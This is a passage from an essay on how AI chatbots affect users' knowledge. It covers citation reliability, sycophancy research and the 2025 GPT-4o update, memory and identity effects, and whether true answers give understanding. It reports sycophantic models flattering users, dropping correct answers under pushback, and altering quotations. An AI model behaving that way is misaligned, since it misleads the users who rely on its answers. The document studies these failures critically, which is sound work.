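Other figures are slightly higher but still low. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. A source's reputation can also affect readers who never open it. The BBC has found that people are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, even if the answer is wrong.

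A search chatbot attaches links to nearly everything it writes, true or false, so by Goldman's rule a link alone should barely change the reader's confidence in a claim. An unopened citation could be evidence if models cited sources mainly when they were right. Human authors come close to this, because someone who invents a reference risks her reputation if a reader looks it up.

Opening even a few links at random is worthwhile, for the same reason as checking a sample of doses. If half the claims in a report lack support, five random checks have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one unsupported claim. The nurse should still check the dose she is about to give, since a random sample may not include it.

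### Making checks cheaper

People would probably check more if it took less effort. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that in a research report by an AI agent, every key claim should link to the specific evidence for it and show how the evidence bears on the claim. The system should also point out where sources contradict each other. A list of everything the agent did is not enough, because it doesn't show which page supports which sentence.

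Giving the supporting passage with each claim could save users a lot of time. Suppose a report makes 40 claims, and finding the relevant sentence in a long web page takes three minutes per claim. Checking them all takes two hours. If the report supplies the passages and each takes 15 seconds to read, checking them all takes ten minutes.

The passage has to come from the source itself. A model that writes out a quotation can change it, as Gemini did with the Radio France transcript. Since 2025, Anthropic has offered developers a feature that returns the exact passage in a document behind a claim, which Onweller and colleagues mention as an advance in producing citations. An exact passage helps show that the source exists and what it says, but not whether the source is any good. An exact quotation from the Radio France segment would still have been a joke, so the user also needs to see what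 kind of source it is and when it appeared.

Automatic link checks have the best test results so far. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tries each link and looks up the dead ones in the archive, so that the models could replace bad links before answering. The share of links the program found dead fell from 16 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify 10 to 20 percent of the final links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the program but kept proposing links the program had already flagged.

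This repairs only the first step, which was already the strongest in Onweller's audit. It might even make things worse for a user who takes a broken link as a warning, since a model could replace it with a working one that doesn't support the claim either. A developer could also automate the support check by having a second model compare each claim with its source and remove or flag the ones that fail, although the second model will make mistakes too.

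*From Fluent to Verifiable* presents its argument without testing it on users, and Ding's results are a reason to do so. Quoted passages look even more reassuring than numbered links, so they may raise trust among people who never read them. A fair test would include some claims that their quoted passages don't support and check whether users reject only those claims.

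## Does giving users what they ask for make answers less true?

A user can ask for a short answer, quoted sources or a warning about doubtful claims without asking for anything false. Such requests are the best argument for letting users decide how a model answers them. But users also reveal, often unintentionally, which answer they would like to hear. A model that gives them that answer will tell some of them false things, which is the best argument for holding models to a common standard.

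Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. A model should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the model endorses a claim it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. When a nurse writes that she thinks the dose is 100 mg, answering "yes" is sycophantic if the correct dose is 50 mg, but not if it is 100 mg.

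### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use people's choices between pairs of replies to build a reward model, a program that predicts which reply people will prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters tend to prefer replies that accept the user's premise, the reward model can learn to reward agreement in general, and further training then increases agreement with false premises too.

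The raters' bias toward agreement is weaker than this explanation might suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three public collections of raters' choices between replies. When one reply was more agreeable than the other, raters preferred it about 59 percent of the time in two collections and 52 percent in the third. Some of these preferences were harmless because the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, the preference for agreement was much stronger than average when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In the third collection, which sampled people from five countries to study differences in values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. So the bias depends on who is rating and what they think they are judging.

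Training can amplify a small bias. Many developers now have a language model rate answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write criteria for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony still rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model to score well on each value or on its opposite. After 10 training steps, the copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 3 points (39.9 percent against 36.9). The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to show it.

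### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

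The tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company decided to release it based on the test results and the users' response. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's remedies for a model that pleased people too much included more personalisation. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said users should have more control over how ChatGPT behaves. This also gives people more of what they want, but they can choose a setting before they know what the answer will be. A setting records what someone wants from replies in general, whereas a thumbs-up records only that she liked a particular reply when she read it. For example, she may ask for blunt criticism in her settings and still press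 thumbs-down when she gets it.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had a simulated user repeatedly push it towards wrong answers. With no special instructions, its accuracy was 59.6 percent. Accuracy rose to 81.9 percent when the instructions put accuracy ahead of agreement and fell to 8.7 percent when they put agreement first. A user could write the accuracy instruction herself, so giving users what they ask for can also make answers truer.

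Naveed and Fain had 398 people either discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, or get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the version without special instructions. They had little chance to notice factual errors in these tasks, so their ratings mostly reflect how it felt to talk to each version. Training a model on such ratings would still make it less accurate.

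### How often models give way

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites two studies of sycophancy. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed with a user's wrong belief 63.7 percent of the time on average when the user made a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X". Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 percent of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but the models went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 percent of cases. Counting every concession to a user therefore greatly overstates how often models replace right answers with wrong ones.

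A model also gives way more easily when it was uncertain to begin with. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that asking "Are you sure?" makes chat models drop a right answer on 10 to 80 percent of questions, depending on the model and the wording. A high rate may mean that the user has a lot of influence or that the model held its answers weakly. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) looked separately at questions on which a model was initially uncertain. After the user stated a wrong belief, Qwen adopted it in 56.1 percent of these cases and Doubao in 39.8 percent, with both models set to reason before replying. Answering "I don't know" would have served the user much better in these cases.

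### What agreement does to people's judgement

A sycophantic model can mislead people even if everything it tells them is true. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, each person told a chatbot their guess and how confident they were, and the chatbot showed them more sequences that fit the rule.

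Suppose she guesses that the numbers are even and rise by 2, and the chatbot shows her 8-10-12. If she thinks it picked a sequence at random, this is very strong evidence for her guess. With even numbers up to 100, the true rule allows 125,000 sequences and hers allows only 48, so a random pick is about 2,600 times as likely to be 8-10-12 if her rule is right. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it matched her guess, the sequence is no evidence of which rule is right, and she can become more confident in a wrong guess even though her reasoning is sound.

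Of the people who used ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9 percent found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw random even numbers. The ordinary version also raised people's confidence about as much as versions the researchers had told to be sycophantic.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied personal disputes in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, 11 models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up about 1 point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to make amends than those who talked to the other. They also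 trusted their chatbot more.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first reported which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. It offered 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had discussed the decision with the chatbot than if they hadn't. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

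Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect a chatbot to take their side, so they discount its agreement but still learn from the facts it mentions. Under Goldman's rule, users are right to discount it, because agreement they would get whether or not they were correct shouldn't make them much more confident. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than people were used to, the benefit of using it shrank. Cheng and colleagues' results don't contradict this benefit, because they compared a sycophantic chatbot with a candid one, not with no chatbot. A sycophantic adviser is probably worse than a candid one but, for ordinary decisions, still better than none. It is a poor choice for someone testing a hunch with no other evidence, like the people guessing the number rule.

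Users also seem to want only so much agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain's participants liked the sycophantic versions no better than the ordinary one. People seem to object when a model agrees with them less than they are used to, but they don't seem to want more agreement than usual.

### Memory and identity

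The profiles that chatbots build from past conversations record who a user is and what she thinks, unlike the epistemic profile that Clark and colleagues propose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a one-paragraph description of an invented user before messages written to get a model to agree with that user. The description increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else had almost no effect.

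In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on moral questions than on scientific ones. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, and later asked the model a question it would get wrong if it relied on that belief. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a right answer to the one the user's belief favoured. Mem0 is a commercial system that condenses conversations into short notes.

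| | Whole conversation in view | Notes from Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Moral questions | 5.7% | 41.2% |

The researchers mostly blame the note-taking, which tends to keep what the user believed and lose the assistant's correction. Models made far fewer errors on moral questions when the user had conceded the mistake in the conversation. With notes of true beliefs, models correctly answered most of the moral questions they had first got wrong. So memory makes a model follow the user's beliefs more closely, whether those beliefs are right or wrong.

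On factual questions, a user's profile seems to matter less than an opinion stated in the question. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that a user's stated opinion lowered accuracy on philosophy questions by an average of 14 percentage points without personalisation and 15 with it. For eight of the nine models, personalisation made no significant difference to how often they agreed with a wrong belief. Profiles matter more for personal advice. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 students and found that memory profiles made Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice 45 percent more agreeable and Claude Sonnet 4's 33 percent more, while GPT 5.1's didn't change significantly.

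A user's stated identity can affect the accuracy of the answers she gets, even if she expresses no opinion. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) began each question with a statement such as "I am a senior citizen". Llama 3.3's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions varied by up to 3.8 points between identities. The model's internal activity distinguished true answers from false ones about equally well for every identity, so the identity had changed the model's answers without changing what it had learned.

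Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, put real people's earlier chats in front of new questions. In some fields, two models answered more than half the questions differently depending on the writer's ethnicity or gender. This makes the effect sound larger than it is, because a question counted if the chance of a "yes" shifted by a statistically significant amount, and with about 8,000 conversations that shift can be very small. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. Still, the way a patient writes shouldn't affect at all whether a model says a symptom needs a doctor.

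### Open questions and settled ones

Users may ask for several points of view or for a straight answer, and either request can make an answer misleading if it doesn't fit the question. Asking for several views can lead to false balance, which means presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces false balance to people applying the good journalistic habit of showing both sides to verifiable facts as well as to opinions. The opposite mistake is to give one answer to an open question as if there were no others.

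Hedging can produce false balance without adding any viewpoints, because a phrase like "the debate continues" makes a settled matter sound open. Hedging can also make an answer to an open question useless. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes "verdict avoidance", in which a model lists facts on both sides at length and never weighs them. A model shouldn't do this even when a user asks for neutrality. As *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out, a model that never persuaded anybody would have to hide the facts most likely to change the user's mind.

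Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much models narrow open questions. They define epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model makes available. If *A* is the set of valid answers to a question and *A*′ is the set the model gives, its coverage is the share of *A* that appears in *A*′:

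coverage = |*A* ∩ *A*′| / |*A*|

For example, mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The researchers asked models for a proof ten times and got Euclid's every time, a coverage of 0.5 percent. They also asked for stories about well-known members of various professions. In ten tries, a model named between 1.9 and 4 different people on average. Together, the models named only 2 to 24 percent of the people on Wikipedia's lists, depending on the profession.

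Low coverage isn't always a fault, as Kirsten and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who asks for a story about a well-known chemist has asked for a famous name, and most students should probably see Euclid's proof first. The drawback is easier to see across a whole population, because millions of people may get the same example. More encouragingly, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that the variety of claims in models' answers has generally increased over time.

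Users can get more varied answers by requesting several at once or asking for alternatives afterwards. Doing so produced more distinct valid names from every model that the researchers tested this way. But when the researchers kept asking for names a model hadn't yet given, some models began to supply invalid ones, and 71 percent of Qwen 2.5's names were invalid. A user who asks for ten proofs may therefore get three valid proofs and seven invalid ones, when the model should have stopped after the third.

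### A line between delivery and conclusions

These results suggest a compromise between user-set terms and a common standard. Users could choose how a model delivers an answer, including its length, level of detail, sources and tolerance for error, but not which factual conclusions it reaches. The replies to the student and the reporter who asked about Machado's Nobel Prize fit this compromise, because they differed but rested on the same estimate of whether she had won.

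A tester can check whether a user's opinion changes a model's claims by asking the same question several times and varying only the opinion the user states. Suppose two people ask whether a city's ban on plastic bags reduced litter. One says she has always supported the ban, and the other says he has always thought it pointless. The replies may differ in tone, but if the model tells her that litter fell by a third and tells him that the effect is unclear, their opinions have changed its claims. The tester should also compare what each reply leaves out, because *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that one-sided selection of facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while validation only made the chatbot more enjoyable.

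Testers don't need an answer key to check whether a model's answers change with the user's opinion. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions twice, with the user stating a different opinion each time. If it gives opposite answers to 12 of the questions, at least 12 of its 200 replies must be wrong. However, a model that is wrong every time would also pass, so testers need to measure accuracy as well.

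Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, ran a check of this kind on three small models, asking about climate change, vaccines and evolution while varying the user's doubts from none to strong. None of the models resorted to false balance on climate change, and Llama affirmed the scientific consensus roughly three times as often. But Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened slightly when the user was sceptical, and so did its statements of established fact over five rounds of growing scepticism about climate change. A model that passes on one subject, or in a single reply, can therefore still fail on another subject or in a longer conversation.

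One objection is that a user's opinion can be evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often move towards a claim whether or not it is the user's own, and move further if its source seems reliable. A doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion would expect her own opinion to have some influence on the colleague's. But a user who wants to weigh the model's answer against her own view needs an answer that her view hasn't influenced. If she supplies evidence, such as a test result, the answer should change. Tests for sycophancy should therefore vary the user's opinion and keep the evidence the same.

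Zhang and colleagues built a system that tries to enforce much the same line for identity. It removes identity details that don't matter to the question, generates an answer, adjusts the style, and then checks that the meaning hasn't changed. The system reduced differences between identities by 77 percent on average, but that figure covers the neutral answers before any restyling, so it doesn't show that a model can change its manner without changing its claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give reason to doubt that it can, citing work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. Developers should repeat the check with the question fixed and only the tone setting changed.

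### Hard cases

This line is hardest to draw for preferences about sources. Suppose a user tells a model to rely only on websites run by opponents of vaccination, then asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism. Her choice of sources is a matter of delivery, but it also settles the conclusion. The model could report what those sites claim, attribute it to them, and add that medical research has found no link. It shouldn't say in its own voice that the vaccine causes autism. The same rule covers a user who accepts only clinical trials and asks about a remedy that nobody has tested. The model should tell her that there are no trials, not that the remedy doesn't work.

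Without the setting, a model would still favour some sources over others. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compared how people and models respond to a scientist and a spiritual leader. On obscure New Age statements, adults in 24 countries favoured the scientist, but models favoured the spiritual leader unless the statement used the vocabulary of physics. A user who asks for scientific sources may therefore be correcting a bias in the model's default behaviour.

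Some users openly ask for a one-sided argument. A student might, for example, need a speech in favour of nuclear power for a debate. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) treats writing the speech as neutral and refusing as a failure of neutrality. That seems right, because the student knows she is getting one side. The claims in the speech should still be true, and if she later asks whether nuclear power is safe, the model shouldn't keep arguing for one side.

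In personal advice, users' values should affect the recommendation. Someone who cares most about security and someone who cares most about freedom may get different advice about the same job offer, as long as both get the same facts. Disputes with other people are harder, because each side wants to hear that it was right and there may be no agreed answer. A tester can describe the same quarrel from each person's point of view, as Naveed and Fain did with pairs of Reddit posts. If the model puts all the blame on the other person in both versions, at least one of its answers is false.

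## Is a true answer enough without understanding?

Suppose a model correctly tells a nurse to halve a patient's dose and links to a good source. She now knows what to give but may not know why. If she also learns that the drug leaves the body through the kidneys, and that this patient's kidneys work at about half the normal rate, she understands the advice. She can then work out that the dose may have to rise if the kidneys recover, and would be suspicious if a model recommended the same cut for a patient with healthy kidneys.

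Goldman judges sources by how many true beliefs they leave people with, and gives no extra credit for understanding. A user could come away from a chatbot with a hundred true beliefs and be unable to explain any of them.

### Can one person give another understanding?

Philosophers mostly agree that people can pass on knowledge by telling each other things, but they disagree about whether people can pass on understanding this way. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, calls those who think they can optimists and those who deny it pessimists. Someone might learn from a fire officer that faulty wiring burned her house down, for example, and still have no idea how it could start a fire.

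The pessimists' best evidence comes from classrooms. Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, recalls a lecture course on a difficult theory of the mind. She trusted the professor and believed everything she was told about the theory, but she understood it only after going home and drawing diagrams. A student can accept every sentence of a correct lecture without seeing how the sentences fit together. Gordon concludes that a speaker can't simply give a listener understanding, but can help by correcting a false belief that is in the way, pointing out a connection, or asking a question that leads the listener to it.

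Hazlett is an optimist, and he answers several pessimist arguments:

- Pessimists say that understanding is an intellectual achievement. But someone who comes home to a shredded pillow, and a dog chewing on a scrap of it, understands what happened without any effort.
- They say that understanding comes with a feeling of things falling into place, which nobody can pass on. Hazlett thinks this feeling is a result of understanding, as when a driver suddenly realises that the parking brake is still on.
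- They say that understanding consists of abilities, such as predicting what would happen in a new case, and that abilities take practice. Hazlett replies that people have these abilities *because* they understand. He adds that some abilities need no practice, since a chef can explain in a minute how to tell by touch whether a steak is done.

Hazlett also thinks that pessimists have too simple a picture of testimony, in which a speaker states a fact and a listener believes it. People also explain things, using comparisons and answering questions. If the listener accepts an explanation because she trusts the speaker, can refer doubters to him, and can blame him if it turns out to be wrong, Hazlett sees no reason to deny that the speaker has passed on his understanding.

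A chatbot can offer comparisons and answer follow-up questions. But if nobody takes responsibility for its answers, its user has no one to refer doubters to and no one to blame. She can still examine the explanation herself. For a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, that may be enough, because once she follows each step she no longer has to trust the model. The nurse can see that slower kidneys would call for a smaller dose, but she still has to trust someone else that this drug leaves the body through the kidneys.

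An explanation can also make sense and be false. ChatGPT gave Earp a plausible explanation for a mistake he hadn't made, telling him that people loosely call the Sakharov Prize a peace prize.

### Reflective justification

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots may damage people's understanding even if their answers are reliable. The argument relies on the idea of reflective justification, which a person has when she can see for herself the reasons that make a belief true or likely. Someone who accepts Pythagoras's theorem because engineers have used it successfully for centuries has a reliable belief. Someone who has worked through a proof also has reflective justification. Hila's argument runs roughly as follows:

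1. Models have no access to the reasons behind their answers. They reliably transmit information that people have already reasoned through.
2. A person who can get reliable answers without effort has less incentive to learn the reasons.
3. If enough people stop learning the reasons, fewer will be able to notice errors or improve on what is known.
4. Models learn from what people write, so in time their own answers will suffer.

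The first step does no harm by itself because, as Baggio argues, a source may be able to pass on knowledge it lacks. The second is more worrying. Oddly, its danger grows as models improve, because people have to keep thinking for themselves when a model is often wrong.

One reply is that most human knowledge already rests on experts whose reasons the rest of us can't follow. Few people who believe that the Sun runs on nuclear fusion could defend the claim against a determined sceptic. Hila accepts this. Nobody has time to justify more than a fraction of what they believe. Commuters cross a bridge without checking the engineer's equations, and the engineer relies on equations that other people derived.

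Hila answers that this arrangement works only because somebody in each field has done the reasoning, so people have a duty to reason carefully in their own field and to judge their sources in others. This makes the complaint narrower and much more plausible. A nurse can ask a chatbot about the Nobel Peace Prize without neglecting that duty, but if she stops learning why doses change, she gives up reasoning that patients and colleagues rely on her to do. Lange similarly worries that specialists could lose the skill to catch a system's mistakes.

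The later steps are predictions, and Hila offers no measurements to support them. Hila also concedes that the problem might partly correct itself, because a shortage of reliable knowledge would give people new incentives to reason. The first step has become harder to defend, because in November 2026 a model helped to prove something that no person had established before.

### A proof that hardly anyone could follow

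The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at some well-understood points and at points on one particular line. If this is true, mathematicians can estimate very accurately how many prime numbers there are below any given number.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. It came without a paper, and Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved. A proof of this importance usually takes months to check, as Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, but this one took a day.

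Understanding the AI proof is taking longer. It is certainly correct but almost unreadable, and Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a version in ordinary language would run to 60,000 pages. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes a rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians can read this 900-page draft, but they were still working through it in late November and couldn't yet rely on it.

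An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides Alpöge's argument into 14 components and links them to the code. In outline, it goes like this:

1. A certain sum over the prime numbers stays below a limit throughout some long stretches of numbers, and there are such stretches as far out as one cares to look.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, the sum would break the limit somewhere in those stretches. So there are no zeros to the right.
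3. The zeros are arranged symmetrically about the line, so there are none to the left either.

A reader who follows these steps learns a little about why the hypothesis is true, but almost all of the difficulty is in showing that the limit in step 1 holds. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, building on other people's simplification and exposition of the proof. Holtz acknowledges that one arithmetic bound is not derived, so a reader who wants certainty still has to rely on the computer for that bound.

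The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians value proofs because they provide reasons that don't depend on anyone's word. In principle, a mathematician can check a proof alone, but only if she can understand it. A good proof also contains ideas that she can share and use elsewhere. They think the AI proofs lack these qualities.

The word "empty" seems too strong. Hundreds of papers and books work out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and the results that depended only on the hypothesis are now established. But De Toffoli and Duede have a point that something is missing. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so learning that it is true changed few minds. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require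 new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Mathematicians will get that benefit only once they understand the proof.

The case also complicates Hila's view that experts understand things on everyone else's behalf. In the days after the announcement, an expert in number theory who hadn't worked through the code could only rely on the proof without understanding it, much as a commuter relies on a bridge. In an earlier post on Springer Nature's Research Communities site, *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (2026), Hila had called AI proofs certified in Lean the sharpest case of reliable knowledge that people can use without understanding. Yet within two weeks of the announcement, people were simplifying, mapping and rewriting the Riemann proof, which suggests that a certified answer can also prompt people to look for the reasons.

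### What the checker establishes

A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way of writing this in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No checker would accept a proof of that version. But if a slip had produced a statement that was true and easy to prove, the checker would have accepted a proof that brought Fermat's theorem no closer to being proved.

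In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how people ruled out such problems:

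- The formal statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, given the standard axioms of set theory.

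Williams observes that the proof could now be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That is a very good reason to believe the result, but relying on it is more like trusting a set of thermometers than following an argument. Most people also take the word of those who ran the checks.

This trust applies to one statement, not to the source that produced it. The proof would stand even if Claude were wrong about everything else in mathematics, so nobody has to estimate Claude's track record or ask whether it was being sycophantic. Chatbot users rarely have this advantage. Whether Machado won the Nobel Peace Prize, for example, can't be derived from axioms because it depends on what a committee in Oslo decided. A program that checks reasoning has no access to that decision.

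Users can partly check some everyday answers. A nurse can use a calculator to confirm that half of 100 mg is 50 mg, and a programmer can run a model's code to see if it works. But the calculation doesn't show whether halving the dose was right, just as checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether the theorem is the one its author meant.

### What people learn when a model does the work

Hila's prediction that reliable answers weaken the incentive to learn is at least partly testable. In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, Melumad and Yun (2025) had people research a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, with either a chatbot or a web search, and then write advice for a friend. The chatbot users' advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and varied less from person to person. Readers who didn't know how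 the writers had done their research were less inclined to follow the chatbot users' advice.

The difference remained when the researchers gave both groups the same facts, either as one summary or spread over several web pages. It also remained when the chatbot supplied links, because people who already had a summary saw little reason to open them. Melumad and Yun think people learn more when they have to find and combine the information themselves. This is plausible, but short advice doesn't prove shallow understanding, since someone who put less effort into the research may also have put less into the writing.

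Exams measure learning more directly. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, worked with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others had a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers and drew on teachers' notes about common mistakes. A third group had only their books and notes. All of them then took an exam without any of these aids. The table compares the two chatbot groups with the third:

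| | Practice, with the chatbot | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor version | 127% better | About the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the solution. The underlying model, GPT-4, is old by now, but a better one would probably have raised the practice marks further without giving pupils any more practice at solving problems. The tutor version avoided the harm, but disappointingly, it didn't improve exam results despite the large gains in practice.

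Adults learning a professional skill show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they hadn't used before. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one, and they didn't complete the tasks significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code. That comparison is weaker evidence, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and the keener learners may have asked more questions.

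A chatbot can also teach very well. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared a specially designed AI tutor with a well-taught physics class at Harvard. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tutor took them through problems one step at a time and drew on solutions the teachers had written. The researchers tested students soon after each lesson, so the study doesn't show how much they remembered months later.

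These experiments support the second step of Hila's argument as it applies to people who let a model do work they are supposed to be learning from. They don't show that using a model makes people understand less in general. None of them lasted long enough, or covered enough of the population, to test whether a whole society's knowledge would decline.

### Do people think they understand more than they do?

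De Ridder worried about illusions of understanding before chatbots were common. He thinks that real understanding requires grasping why something is so and how things fit together. The illusion is worse than ignorance in one respect, because someone who has it sees no reason to keep looking. Hazlett's point about the feeling of things falling into place helps explain how the illusion can arise. If that feeling is only a usual result of understanding, something else can cause it, such as a smoothly written paragraph.

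There is some direct evidence that searching the web can make people overestimate their own knowledge. In *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015), people looked up answers to questions such as how a zipper works. Afterwards, they rated their ability to explain unrelated topics higher than people who hadn't searched rated theirs. What they had read couldn't have helped with those topics, so they seem to have mistaken access to information for knowledge of their own.

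To show that chatbots cause the same illusion, researchers have to compare what people think they have learned with what they have actually learned. Bastani's study made this comparison. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam but didn't think that it had harmed their learning, which is close to what de Ridder describes. But in Melumad and Yun's study, people who used a chatbot felt that they had learned less than people who used a search did, so although their knowledge may have been shallow, they weren't under an illusion about it.

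The difference may have arisen because the pupils had just watched themselves get many problems right, whereas the people learning about gardens had only read a summary. If so, the illusion is most likely when a model helps someone produce something, such as a solution or an essay, that would normally be evidence of their own ability. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. An easy experiment would be to have some people read a model's solution and others submit it as their own work, then ask both groups to predict their marks on a test.

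### When to ask for an explanation or a hint

A user should be able to ask for an explanation, a question or a hint instead of an answer, but these aren't always suitable. A nurse who needs a dose in the middle of a shift should get it immediately, and quizzing her first on how kidney function affects it would be irritating and dangerous. A trainee working through practice cases needs that kind of question, or a hint, before being given the answer.

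Whether a true answer is enough depends mostly on what the user will have to do later without the model. She needs the reasons if she will face similar cases by herself, has to notice when an answer is wrong, or has to defend the answer to someone else, like the student preparing for a seminar on Venezuelan politics. The reporter checking a sentence about Machado only has to get the fact right.

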